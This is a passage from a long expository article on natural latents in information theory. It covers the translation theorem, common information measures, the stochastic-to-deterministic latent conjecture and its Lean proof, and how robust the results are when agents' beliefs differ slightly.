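She could also choose a latent that is informative but incomplete. Whether the ball is green, for example, is a function of any mediator Bob could have. But when the ball is not green, both pictures still show the same color, red or blue, so this latent leaves 0.5 bits of dependence unexplained. Requiring mediation ensures that the latent Alice can translate captures everything that links X and Y.

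The guarantee also holds in only one direction. If Bob's latent is Alice's whole picture, it determines the colour, but the colour doesn't determine whether her picture has a glint. Each latent is guaranteed to be a function of the other only if both are natural.

#### Why the data must have two parts

Suppose the data consisted of X alone. Mediation would hold trivially, because there would be no second variable for X to depend on. Bob could use a constant as his latent, and Alice could use X. Her latent would be a function of every part of the data, since there is only one part, but Bob's constant would not determine it. The proof fails at the step that requires two independent ways of computing the same value.

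If there are more than two parts, Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's whenever two of the parts are independent given Bob's latent and each of those two parts alone determines Alice's latent.

How the agents divide the data affects which latents are natural. Suppose two cameras film the kitchen light and two film the hall light, and people switch the lights on and off independently. If X is one camera from each room and Y is the other two, the natural latent is the state of both lights. If X is the two kitchen cameras and Y is the two hall cameras, then X and Y are independent and the natural latent is a constant. Alice and Bob could therefore agree completely on the probabilities and still have no informative latent to translate if they grouped the cameras the second way.

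Grouping observations can also reduce the errors. A single roll of a die gives little information about its bias, so the bias is far from redundant over a thousand separate rolls. If the rolls are grouped into two batches of 500, each batch gives a decent estimate. Wentworth and Lorell generally recommend combining many small observations into a few large ones, because their proven bounds get worse as the number of parts grows.

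#### Theories that replace one another

Wentworth and Lorell also apply the theorem to scientific change. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory makes the same predictions but explains the dependence between the two parts with new latents. Then any natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents. A physicist who knew only thermodynamics could have worked out that any later theory of gases that explained the dependence between two regions would need latents that determine the temperature, even if the theory had no word for it.

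This is compatible with Johannesson's result, because two theories could share the temperature and still be irreconcilable about everything else they posit. If a rival theory's latents leave some of the dependence between X and Y unexplained, the theorem only shows that the uncertainty about the old latent could grow by as much as the amount unexplained.

### Two batches of coin flips

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol is about to flip a biased coin that lands heads with probability p, and she considers every p from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, then does the same again. Each median is whichever side came up more often, unless there is an exact tie, which has a probability of only about 0.1%.

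Let X be the first batch, Y the second, Λ the coin's bias p, and Λ′ the majority result in the first batch. The errors are:

- I(X;Y|Λ) = 0, because the flips are independent given p.
- H(Λ′|X) = 0, because Carol computes the majority from X.
- H(Λ′|Y) ≈ 0.058 bits, because the second batch usually, but not always, has the same majority as the first.

Wentworth and Lorell compute the last figure by summing over all the million or so pairs of head counts, and they check it with a rough estimate. A thousand flips give p to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the first only if p is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That has a probability of 0.06, and the doubt is then about one bit.

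Their general bound counts the larger redundancy error twice, so it guarantees that p determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. They leave it to the reader to show that half of this is enough. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate gives a bound of 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits.

The true value of H(Λ′|Λ) is lower still, at about 0.041 bits. Y leaves more uncertainty about the majority than p does, because chance in the second batch adds to chance in the first. This widens the range of p over which the majority is in doubt by a factor of √2. But no bound below 0.058 bits could hold for every mediator, because Y is itself a mediator and leaves exactly that much uncertainty about the majority.

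Neither variable in the example is a natural latent. The majority is nearly redundant, but it is a poor mediator. The two batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, and the majority leaves about 2.9 of them unexplained, since it doesn't distinguish a coin with p = 0.6 from one with p = 0.9. The exact bias mediates perfectly but isn't redundant, because no finite batch determines it exactly. A rounded value of p falls between the two on both counts.

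### Agents who see different data

In Wentworth and Lorell's earlier version of the example, Alice flips the first batch and Bob flips the second. If each reports the majority in their own batch, the reports match about 98.2% of the time. The redundancy condition makes this possible because it means each agent can work out the variable alone. More generally, Bob's best guess at a variable Λ′ from his own data is wrong with probability at most H(Λ′|Y)/2. Here that bound is 2.9%, and the actual error rate is 1.8%.

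The translation theorem compares two models that each cover both X and Y, and it holds before anyone has looked at any data. Under the theorem, Bob's latent determines Alice's, but Bob may not know the value of his own. Suppose his latent for the two pictures of the ball is Alice's picture, and his camera shows green with no glint. He can't tell whether her picture has a glint, so he is unsure of his latent's value. But both possible values translate to "green", so he still knows the value of Alice's latent. He can always work out her latent this way when it is exactly redundant, because every value of his latent that is possible given y translates to g(y).

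Even then, Alice and Bob may use different labels. If each independently adopts the ball's colour as a latent, Alice might number the colours 1, 2, 3 and Bob 3, 1, 2. This is Quine's switch of "electron" and "molecule" again, and it does not prevent translation. In extraction, it would keep their values from matching, so the players agree on labels beforehand. They can define the labels by the observations, for instance by using 1 for the value that goes with a red picture.

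The theorem doesn't apply if Alice has only seen X and doesn't know how it relates to Y. She can't tell from her own pictures that Bob's camera will show the same colour but not necessarily the same glint. To find out which features of X are redundant, she needs the joint distribution of X and Y, or paired examples from which to learn it.

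## Do such variables exist in noisy data?

An exact natural latent exists only if the common part of X and Y also mediates between them, as the ball's colour does. The noisy-copy source has no exact natural latent, even if the noise flips only one bit in a million. Real measurements nearly always contain noise, so the translation theorem is useful in practice only if approximate natural latents exist and their errors are small.

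### The smallest explanation of a correlation

Some mediators contain far more information than others. *Wyner common information* is the least information about the data that an exact mediator can contain. It is the minimum of I(X,Y;Λ) over all latents Λ for which I(X;Y|Λ) = 0.

For the noisy-copy source, the best mediator is the hidden fair bit of which X and Y are separate noisy copies. Each copy has an error rate of a = (1 − √(1 − 2q))/2. The pair (X, Y) has an entropy of 1 + h(q) bits, and h(a) bits of uncertainty remain about each copy once the hidden bit is known. The hidden bit therefore contains

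1 + h(q) − 2h(a)

bits of information about the pair, and Wyner proved that no other mediator contains less. With q = 0.01, a is about 0.005 and h(a) about 0.046, which gives 1.081 − 0.091 ≈ 0.990 bits.

| Noise q | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden bit contains more than the mutual information because it has to predict each flip better than the flips predict each other. The gap can be large. Suppose Bob sees each of Alice's flips with probability 0.4 and otherwise sees a blank. The mutual information is 0.4 bits per flip, but the Wyner common information is h(0.4), or about 0.97 bits, by a formula of Paul Cuff's that Yu and Tan give. If Bob sees at least half the flips, the Wyner common information is one bit, so no mediator is smaller than X itself.

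Yu and Tan also describe a storage problem, due to Gray and Wyner, in which both kinds of common information are the size of a file. Someone with long strings of X and Y writes one file for both agents, one for Alice only, and one for Bob only. Alice must reconstruct X from her two files, and Bob must reconstruct Y from his.

If the three files together must be as short as possible, the shared file needs at least the Wyner common information per draw. At q = 0.01, the shared file takes 0.990 bits per draw and each private file takes 0.046, totaling 1.081. But Alice then reads 1.035 bits per draw, although her flip has only one bit of entropy. If instead neither agent may read more than the entropy of their own data, the shared file can be no longer than the Gács–Körner common information. For the noisy-copy source, the shared file must then be practically empty, and each private file takes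 one bit per draw.

### Why exact natural latents are rare

For any X and Y,

Gács–Körner common information ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ Wyner common information.

The first inequality holds because the mutual information is the entropy of the common part plus any dependence that remains within components. The second holds because all the information X contains about Y must pass through a mediator Λ, so I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Λ) ≤ I(X,Y;Λ).

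An exact natural latent exists if and only if the Gács–Körner common information, the mutual information and the Wyner common information are equal. If such a latent exists, it is the common part, so it contains exactly the Gács–Körner common information. It also mediates between the observations, so the Wyner common information can be no larger. The mutual information always lies between these two quantities, so all three are equal. Conversely, if the three are equal, the observations are independent within each component, so the common part mediates and is a natural latent.

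Loosening the definition of redundancy does not help. A *stochastic natural latent* also mediates, but its redundancy condition requires only that each agent's data add nothing about the latent once the other's data are known. Its redundancy errors are I(Λ;X|Y) and I(Λ;Y|X), in place of H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y). Information theorists call the requirement that both errors be zero the *double Markov* condition. As the proof of the Gács–Körner theorem showed, a variable that meets this condition contains no information about the data beyond the component label. If such a variable also mediates, the component label mediates too, and the three quantities are again equal.

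Noise can break this equality by joining the components, as in the altered 4×4 table, or by creating dependence within them, as when the two cameras' glints tend to agree. Even if the components stay separate, the equality requires the rows within each block to be exactly proportional to one another, which is almost never true of real frequencies.

### What an approximate natural latent costs

The three errors of a stochastic latent obey an identity that holds for any X, Y and Λ:

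I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ).

It follows from counting the same information in different orders.

1. What X adds about Λ for someone who has Y is what both reveal together minus what Y reveals alone: I(Λ;X|Y) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(Y;Λ).
2. X and Λ together reveal a certain amount about Y. Taking X first, it is I(X;Y) + I(Λ;Y|X). Taking Λ first, it is I(Y;Λ) + I(X;Y|Λ). So I(Λ;Y|X) = I(Y;Λ) + I(X;Y|Λ) − I(X;Y).
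3. Adding the two results cancels I(Y;Λ) and leaves the identity.

If Λ mediates exactly, the last term is zero and I(X,Y;Λ) is at least the Wyner common information. The sum of the two redundancy errors is therefore at least the Wyner common information minus the mutual information. For the noisy-copy source, this gap is 0.070 bits at q = 0.01 and 0.342 bits at q = 0.1. The hidden bit achieves this minimum, with two equal redundancy errors.

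For a Gaussian pair with correlation r, the Wyner common information is ½ log₂((1 + r)/(1 − r)) and the mutual information is ½ log₂(1/(1 − r²)), so the gap between them is log₂(1 + r). At r = 0.8, the common information is 1.585 bits and the mutual information is 0.737 bits, a gap of 0.848 bits. Explaining the correlation completely therefore takes more than twice the information the readings share. The best exact mediator has a redundancy error of 0.424 bits on each side.

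Oddly, this error grows as the two readings become more alike, approaching half a bit on each side as r approaches 1. It then drops to zero at r = 1, where the agents can use the reading itself as their latent. The noisy-copy source has no jump because its gap shrinks to zero along with q. When q is small, a single bit is almost always right, so little uncertainty remains. A Gaussian reading has unlimited digits, and however small the noise, each agent's reading gives only partial information about some of them.

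A coin with unknown bias shows where the half bit comes from. Alice has 1,000 flips and Bob has another 1,000, and the bias mediates exactly. If Alice also learns Bob's flips, her sample doubles and the variance of her estimate halves, a gain of ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. The gain is the same if each of them has a million flips. It is much smaller if the data are many single flips and the condition is that one flip adds little to all the others, because one more flip hardly changes an estimate based on thousands.

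#### Trading one error for another

The redundancy errors can be smaller if the latent leaves some dependence unexplained. Suppose the mediation error may be as large as δ bits, and let s be the correlation at which a Gaussian pair would have exactly δ bits of mutual information, so that s = √(1 − 2^(−2δ)). The smallest redundancy error that a latent can have on both sides at once is then

½ log₂((1 + r)/(1 + s)).

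A hidden Gaussian variable achieves this if X and Y are noisy copies of it whose noises have correlation s. To show that nothing does better, one can fix δ in the identity above. Minimising the redundancy errors then means minimising I(X,Y;Λ) among latents that leave at most δ bits unexplained. Yu and Tan define this minimum as a relaxed version of Wyner common information, and Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar calculated it for Gaussian data. At r = 0.8, the trade-off is:

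| Mediation error (bits) | Smallest redundancy error on each side (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.424 |
| 0.05 | 0.258 |
| 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 0.4 | 0.062 |
| 0.737 | 0 |

The first reduction in how much the latent explains lowers the redundancy errors the most. Leaving 7% of the mutual information unexplained cuts them by about 40%. At the other end of the table, where the latent explains almost nothing, each extra bit of redundancy error on each side would let the latent explain about eight more bits of mutual information.

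The errors are all equal when s = r/(1 + r). At r = 0.8, each error is then 0.159 bits, so every latent over this pair has at least one error of 0.159 bits or more. This value approaches 0.208 bits as r approaches 1.

Whether such errors are tolerable depends on how much information the two readings share. At r = 0.5, the balanced error is 0.085 bits, which is 41% of the 0.208 bits of mutual information. At r = 0.999, the error is about 0.207 bits, but the readings share almost 4.5 bits, so it is under 5%. Two observers with very similar views can thus have a rich latent in common with a small relative error. When the views are weakly correlated, the errors are nearly as large as all the information the latent could explain.

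### From a stochastic latent to one both agents can compute

These figures are for stochastic latents, whose redundancy condition is too weak for translation. For example, the hidden Gaussian variable has infinitely many digits, and neither agent's reading comes close to determining them all. The translation theorem needs the strict condition. Wentworth and Lorell call latents that satisfy it *deterministic*. But stochastic latents are easier to look for in data. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, one can search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two.

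A reader's example in the discussion of that post shows how a stochastic latent might lead to a deterministic one. Suppose the temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If you know the temperature, you learn almost nothing more about the mirror from your skin, and if you know the state of the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin. The temperature is then an approximate stochastic latent, although you can't determine it to the nearest degree from either observation. But if fog and goose pimples begin at about the same temperature, you can determine from either one whether the bathroom is above or below that point, and this yes-or-no variable is a deterministic latent.

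In the exact case, the component label is always such a variable. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a similar result holds in the approximate case. The proof had to show that if a stochastic latent has errors of at most ε, some deterministic latent has errors of roughly ε, although errors two or three times as large would have been acceptable.

#### The proof that failed

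Four months later they published a proof of their own and closed the bounty. It had two main steps.

1. Replace the latent's value with a fresh one, drawn using only the probabilities that one agent's data give it. The other agent's data then add nothing about the new value, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. A lemma was supposed to guarantee that this resampling increases the other errors only by a limited factor.
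2. Improve the new latent until no error can fall without another rising. At such an optimum, any two values of the latent imply either identical or non-overlapping distributions for one agent's data. Merging the values with identical distributions leaves a latent that those data determine.

The lemma was wrong. Its proof, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, first hides the latent most of the time, which shrinks all the errors by the same factor. It then uses the approximation that small KL divergences behave like squared distances, and derives a bound of nine times the original error from ordinary geometry.

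In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood noticed that the approximation requires the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities to be close to one for every outcome. Hiding the latent does not achieve this. If one distribution gives an outcome a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.1, scaling both down by a factor of a million makes the difference tiny but leaves the ratio at two.

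Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which resampling multiplied the error by more than ten. Lorell helped strengthen it until the factor had no upper limit. The strengthened examples involve probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their computer searches and dismissed them as rounding errors. Either Gillen or Harwood spent a full day looking for a bug before believing the result.

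The lemma likely fails because KL divergence averages over the original distribution. An outcome that almost never happens has little weight in that average, even if its probability is badly wrong, but resampling can make that outcome common. Lorell later proved that the lemma holds for *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each of two distributions with their average. By that measure, no error after resampling exceeds five times the sum of the original errors. But the bounds on translation use entropy and mutual information, so this result did not repair the theorem.

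#### Evidence that the conjecture was true

The counterexamples refuted the lemma but not the conjecture. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood (2026) looked for data on which every deterministic latent does much worse than the best stochastic one. They scored each latent by the sum of its three errors.

A constant and a copy of either variable are always available as simple deterministic latents. The constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X;Y). A copy of X mediates exactly, so its only error is the redundancy error H(X|Y). For a copy of Y, that error is H(Y|X). The constant therefore has small error when X and Y are nearly independent, and a copy has small error when they are nearly identical.

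The noisy-copy source is hardest at intermediate values of q. At q = 0.11, the constant and the copies all have a total error of about 0.5 bits, while the best stochastic latent found has about 0.275 bits. When X and Y match, this latent equals their common value about 95% of the time, and when they differ, it is a fair coin flip. The ratio of the two totals, 1.82, is the largest that Gillen and Harwood found for any pair of binary variables. Long searches over variables with three values each reached about 1.79. For the noisy-copy source, they showed that no small change improves their stochastic latent, but they did not rule out that a very different one could do better.

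They hoped to prove the general case by showing that every stochastic latent has a total error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). A commenter gave a counterexample in which X and Y are strings of 2k fair bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, but all three quantities equal k bits. A general proof therefore needs a way to find the shared half inside the data, and cannot rely on constants and copies.

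Gillen and Harwood thought that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two. It took seven months.

#### The theorem

In August 2026, Lorell announced a proof after about a month of work with large language models. The models wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem covers any X and Y with finitely many values. For every latent Λ, there is a function Γ of the pair (X, Y) such that

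I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)],

where C is a constant that does not depend on the data or on how many values they can take. Another researcher had already written out the conjecture in Lean by hand, and the proof carries over to that version too.

Lorell's first value for C was 1771. Further work with language models has reduced it to 698 and then to 96. A separate Lean proof shows that C must be at least 1.948, slightly more than the ratio from the noisy-copy source. Lorell expects the best value to be between 2 and 5. Other Lean proofs cover any number of observed variables, with a constant that depends on that number. They apply to latents that any single variable nearly determines, and also to latents that can be worked out only from all but one of the variables.

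The theorem's constant factor of 96 is too large to be useful in practice for most noisy data. The simple latents already have total errors of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X), so the theorem improves on them only when the stochastic latent's total error is less than 1/96 of the smallest of these. For two nearly identical Gaussian readings, the smallest possible stochastic total is about 0.62 bits. Even if the readings are rounded very finely, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent only with a total error of at most 60 bits. A constant latent does as well unless the readings share more than 60 bits, which is far more than ordinary instruments provide.

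The theorem matters more for what happens as the errors shrink, because its bounds shrink in proportion. If Alice has a stochastic latent with a total error of e bits, there is a variable Γ whose total error is at most 96e. Both agents' models already contain Γ, because it is a function of the data. Any exact mediator Bob uses leaves at most 96e bits of uncertainty about Γ. Alice's own latent leaves at most 97e bits, by the same inequality with her mediation error added.

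However, Γ may not determine her latent, because a stochastic latent can include any amount of irrelevant noise. The theorem also gives no quick way to find Γ. If there are finitely many values, one could in principle try every function of the pair, but the number of functions quickly becomes enormous. Lorell describes the Lean proof as unfit to write out in prose, and hopes that a proof with a smaller constant will show how to construct the variable.

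#### Why the errors have to be added together

The noisy-copy source rules out a stronger guarantee, in which Γ would leave no more dependence unexplained than Λ does and only the redundancy errors would grow, by a constant factor.

Let Λ equal X with probability λ and otherwise be blank, with an independent random draw deciding which. Its errors are:

- I(X;Y|Λ) = (1 − λ) I(X;Y), because Λ explains everything when it reveals X and nothing when it is blank.
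- I(Λ;X|Y) = λh(q), because someone who has Y learns h(q) bits about X whenever Λ reveals it.
- I(Λ;Y|X) = 0, because Y adds nothing about Λ for someone who has X.

We want a function Γ of (X, Y) whose mediation error is at most (1 − λ) I(X;Y). A constant doesn't qualify, because its mediation error is the full I(X;Y). So Γ must take different values on at least two of the four pairs 00, 01, 11 and 10.

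Those pairs form a ring in that order, with neighbours sharing either their x or their y. If Γ differs between 00 and 01, then when X = 0, which happens half the time, Alice has uncertainty h(q) about Γ. This adds h(q)/2 to H(Γ|X). Any other two neighbours with different values of Γ also add h(q)/2 to one of the two redundancy errors. If Γ changes anywhere on the ring, it must change at least twice to return to its starting value. The redundancy errors therefore total at least h(q), which is 1/λ times the total for Λ.

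With q = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, Λ has a total redundancy error of about 0.0008 bits, while Γ has an error of at least 0.081 bits, about a hundred times as much. Making λ smaller makes the ratio arbitrarily large. The gap arises because Λ can randomly either copy X or reveal nothing, so its errors can fall anywhere between those of the two options, whereas a function of the data is limited to one or the other.

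The failure depends on the exact limit on mediation error, which the constant exceeds by only 0.009 bits in this example. If Γ's mediation error may be up to twice Λ's, the constant qualifies whenever λ is at most 1/2, and for larger λ a copy of X has less than twice Λ's redundancy error. So the theorem might still be true if each kind of error is allowed to grow by its own constant factor.

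## What happens when the agents' beliefs differ slightly?

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probability to every pair of observations. Real agents rarely match that closely, if only because one of them usually predicts better. Wentworth and Lorell prove that their guarantee still holds with small errors in mediation and redundancy, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, their 2024 post, shows that it can fail when the agents' predictions differ slightly. Even if the KL divergence between the two predictive distributions is at most ε bits, two natural latents can differ in the information they contain about the data by more than a small multiple of ε.

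### The million-bit channel

X is a string of a million random bits sent through a communication channel, and Y is the string that comes out. Y is a copy of X if the channel works, and a million fresh random bits if it is broken. Alice is almost sure that the channel works and Bob is almost sure that it is broken, but each gives the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

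| | Alice's probability | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y match | 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| X and Y differ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ |

(The table ignores the chance of 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ that two unrelated strings match.) Given the row, the agents agree on the probability of each pair of strings, so the KL divergence depends only on the four numbers in the table. Alice thinks the strings nearly always match, and she gives a match about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that Bob does, so the divergence of his distribution from hers is log₂ 2⁵⁰ = 50 bits. The other row contributes almost nothing because Alice gives it so little probability. By symmetry, the divergence in the other direction is also 50 bits.

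Each agent has an excellent natural latent:

- Alice uses X. It mediates exactly, and she can compute it from X. Her only error is H(X|Y), which is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits, because Y fails to reveal X only if the channel is broken.
- Bob uses a constant. It is exactly redundant, and its mediation error is the mutual information of X and Y in his distribution. This is also about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits, because the strings share a million bits only if the channel works.

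If the two distributions were the same, Bob's latent could leave at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ bits of uncertainty about Alice's, but here it leaves a million bits. The inequality behind the theorem still holds, but all the errors in it must be computed from one distribution. In Alice's distribution, Bob's constant leaves a million bits of dependence unexplained, and in Bob's, Y leaves a million bits of uncertainty about X.

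If the strings have N bits and an agent assigns probability 2⁻ᴹ to the other agent's view, the divergence is about M bits, the errors are about N/2ᴹ bits, and the latents differ by N bits. For example, if M = 100 and N = 2⁵⁰, the divergence is about 100 bits, the errors are about 10⁻¹⁵ bits, and the gap between the latents is about 10¹⁵ bits. The gap can therefore grow exponentially with the divergence, even as the latents get closer to natural.

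Fifty bits is arguably not a small divergence, but the hoped-for bound also fails for small ones. Suppose Bob's beliefs stay the same and Alice now thinks the channel works with probability only 0.001. The divergence is then about 0.039 bits in one direction and 0.0014 in the other. Alice can use a latent that equals X when the strings match and is blank otherwise. Its mediation error is practically zero, and each redundancy error is h(0.001), or about 0.011 bits, since neither string alone reveals whether they match. This latent carries about 1,000 bits on average, while Bob's constant still carries none.

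### Should a little evidence change an agent's concepts?

Some readers of the post doubted that the example is a problem. One commenter imagined two rival theories of neural activity in the human brain and a short paper whose experiment decides between them. The paper contains very little information compared with a brain, yet neuroscientists would reasonably reorganise their whole picture of the subject after reading it, and might do so after reading only the abstract and the authors' names. The commenter concluded that the size of an update has no fixed relation to the size of the system it concerns. Another commenter compared the example to a phase change, where a sudden jump is expected, but wanted some assurance that such points are rare.

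I think the channel example supports these readers as far as Alice and Bob's actual beliefs go.

The two agents hold opposite beliefs about whether the channel works, each at odds of a quadrillion to one, so it would be surprising if they explained the data in the same way. The example is more troubling for someone who hoped to certify that two agents share concepts by checking that their predictions diverge only slightly. It is unclear how often real agents differ like this, and one reader doubted that two systems trained on somewhat different data would.

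Another suggestion was that a sensible agent in Alice's position would not use a single latent for the whole mixture. People with two incompatible hypotheses usually keep a separate model of each and try to find out which is right. The latent that is blank unless the strings match comes close to this, since it covers both hypotheses. In the original example, its redundancy errors are only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits in either agent's distribution, so it is a better natural latent for both agents than the ones they chose. If both adopted it, they would have nothing to translate. But they don't have to adopt it, because X and the constant also satisfy the definition of a natural latent with tiny errors.

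*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole in the argument for translation, and notes that the agents could in principle close it by experiment, since they make different predictions. If the channel either always works or never does, one look at both strings is enough to tell which. Experiments help less when the agents disagree about situations neither can bring about.

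### Other measures of closeness

Wentworth and Lorell consider whether KL divergence is the wrong measure, since their two distributions are intuitively very different. They are reluctant to give it up because they want to connect the theory to thermodynamics, which calls for information-theoretic bounds. A commenter proposed comparing distributions by the actions they recommend, arguing that agents want concepts in order to control the world. That would require a measure that accounts for interventions.

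Total variation distance gives a simple guarantee if translation error is measured by how often translation fails rather than by how many bits are missing. Suppose Alice's latent is f(X), and in her model it equals g(Y) except with probability e. If the two agents' predictive distributions are at distance d, then f(X) and g(Y) differ in Bob's model with probability at most e + d. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, X and Y are independent given that latent, so someone who knows it gains nothing from Y when guessing f(X). The best guess from Bob's latent is therefore at least as accurate as g(Y), and is wrong with probability at most e + d.

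Pinsker's inequality limits d to about 0.59√D when the KL divergence is D bits. At 0.01 bits, the disagreement adds at most six percentage points to the failure rate. This is consistent with the 1,000-bit gap above, because someone who always translates Bob's constant as "blank" is right 99.9% of the time in Alice's model and a million bits short the rest of the time. In the original example, d is almost 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

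### Resampling the data

Wentworth and Lorell offer a partial repair in which both agents build their latents by the same procedure. Alice draws a new value X′ from her distribution for X given Y, and a new value Y′ from her distribution for Y given X. Her latent is the pair (X′, Y′). Bob does the same with his distributions. With more than two variables, each agent redraws every variable given all the others.

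In the channel example, Alice's redrawn strings are nearly always copies of the real ones, while Bob's are nearly always noise. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they carry about the data. But for any given data, Bob's recipe produces Alice's typical X′ with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, and her typical Y′ with the same probability, so the divergence between the two recipes is only 100 bits. The agents also agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value of the latent would imply about the data.

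For n variables, the expected divergence between the recipes is at most n times the divergence between the predictive distributions. This is because the divergence between two joint distributions is the sum of the divergence for all the variables but one and the average divergence for the remaining variable given the others. Neither part is negative, so redrawing each of the n variables contributes at most the whole divergence.

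The bound's factor of n cannot be improved for arbitrary distributions, although Wentworth and Lorell call the bound mediocre and expect that someone could improve it. Suppose Alice believes n fair bits always contain an even number of 1s, and Bob believes they are independent. The divergence of Bob's distribution from Alice's is one bit. Alice thinks the other bits determine each bit, while Bob thinks each is a fair coin flip, so every redrawn bit contributes one bit of divergence and the total is exactly n bits. These distributions have no informative natural latent when n is at least three, so a better bound might still hold for distributions that have a good natural latent.

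*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a reason to use this recipe. For three or more variables, if some latent has a mediation error of a and a redundancy error of b, the resampled latent has a redundancy error of at most 9a + 7b, and its mediation error is no larger than its redundancy error. The proof does not cover the channel example, which has only two variables. It also uses the weaker, stochastic redundancy condition. Bob's latent in the example is mostly random noise, so neither agent's latent is a function of the other's.

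### Latents that survive a change of weights

Another approach is to require a latent to remain natural when the weights on the hypotheses change. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* considers a weighted mixture of several distributions. A reader illustrated the idea with a trading firm that averages the predictions of several stock-market models. If a latent called "market factors" is natural for the average however the firm weights the models, it must also be natural for each model separately. If one of the models returned random prices, the latent would stop being natural as that model's weight grew.

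The simplest version assumes that the latent's errors are at most ε for every choice of weights. The errors are then at most ε under each individual distribution, because one choice puts all the weight on that distribution. A second version assumes only that the errors are at most ε at the current weights and don't change to first order when the weights shift slightly. The errors under a distribution with weight α are then at most ε/α.

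That conclusion is correct for redundancy, because the mixture's error is at least the weighted average of the separate errors, none of which is negative. The proof fails for mediation. In an equal mixture of two distributions, one in which Y copies a fair coin flip X and one in which Y is always its opposite, X and Y are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent. If the first distribution has weight w, the constant's mediation error is 1 − h(w), which is flat at w = 1/2, as the theorem requires. But in each distribution separately, the constant's mediation error is one full bit.

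Even the redundancy bound is useless for tiny weights. Alice's latent in the channel example has an error of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits, and dividing that by a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ gives about a million bits. The latent that is blank unless the strings match does much better, because it always mediates almost exactly and has redundancy errors of h(w) when the channel works with probability w, which is never more than one bit. If we required robustness to all weights, we would therefore choose this latent over X, at least if we allowed errors of one bit.

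### Shortest descriptions in place of probabilities

The third repair replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) introduces this approach with a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The customer and bartender are both Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that consider every computable explanation of their data and favour those with shorter programs. If the customer classifies drinks by colour and the bartender by alcohol content, the bartender may serve something the customer didn't expect. The puzzle is why they can usually settle on the same category after one example.

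In this version, the data and the latents are particular strings. A latent mediates if a nearly shortest description of all the data consists of the latent plus a separate addition for each data string. It is redundant if each data string, taken alone, has a nearly shortest description that includes the latent. If one latent mediates to within ε bits and another is redundant to within ε′, a program of length at most of the order of ε + ε′ + log K can compute the second from the first, where K is the complexity of the data. Two natural latents can therefore each be computed from the other by a short program.

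The agents may even start with different priors, expressed as different programming languages. The number of bits needed to simulate one language in the other is added to the errors, so a fifty-bit difference has an effect on the order of fifty bits and cannot grow into a million. The guarantee is only useful for latents with a lot of content. For million-bit strings, the logarithmic term alone is about 20 bits before any constant factor, which is far more than the information in something like the colour of a ball.

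The result also avoids the channel problem partly by assuming that both agents see all the same data, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". Alice and Bob's latents differed because they had different expectations before seeing any data. If both had seen X and Y, they would have known whether the strings matched, and their disagreement about the channel would hardly have mattered. The theorem does not show that agents with different observations will find the same latent.

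It also doesn't show that a natural latent exists. According to the post, most sets of strings may not have one, and a reviewer noted the lack of a rigorous example. The reviewer suggested generating data by running one complex program on many random inputs, and guessed that the program would usually be a natural latent. Finding shortest descriptions is also impossible in general, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

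## Can a whole system of concepts be matched, not only one variable?

A natural latent is a single variable, but agents usually explain their data with many concepts, some broader than others. Suppose three cameras film a room, and Alice and Bob each have a model of all three pictures, X, Y and Z. Every picture shows whether it is day or night. X and Y also show whether a lamp is on, but a pillar hides the lamp in Z. Each picture also has its own flicker, which may be present or absent. We treat these five facts as independent fair coin flips.

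The three pictures have no exact natural latent. Whether it is day is redundant, because every picture shows it, but it doesn't mediate, because X and Y also share the lamp. Day and lamp together mediate, but they aren't redundant, because Z doesn't show the lamp. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to X and Y alone, where the natural latent is day and lamp, and to X and Z alone, where it is just day, but the theorem doesn't connect the two results.

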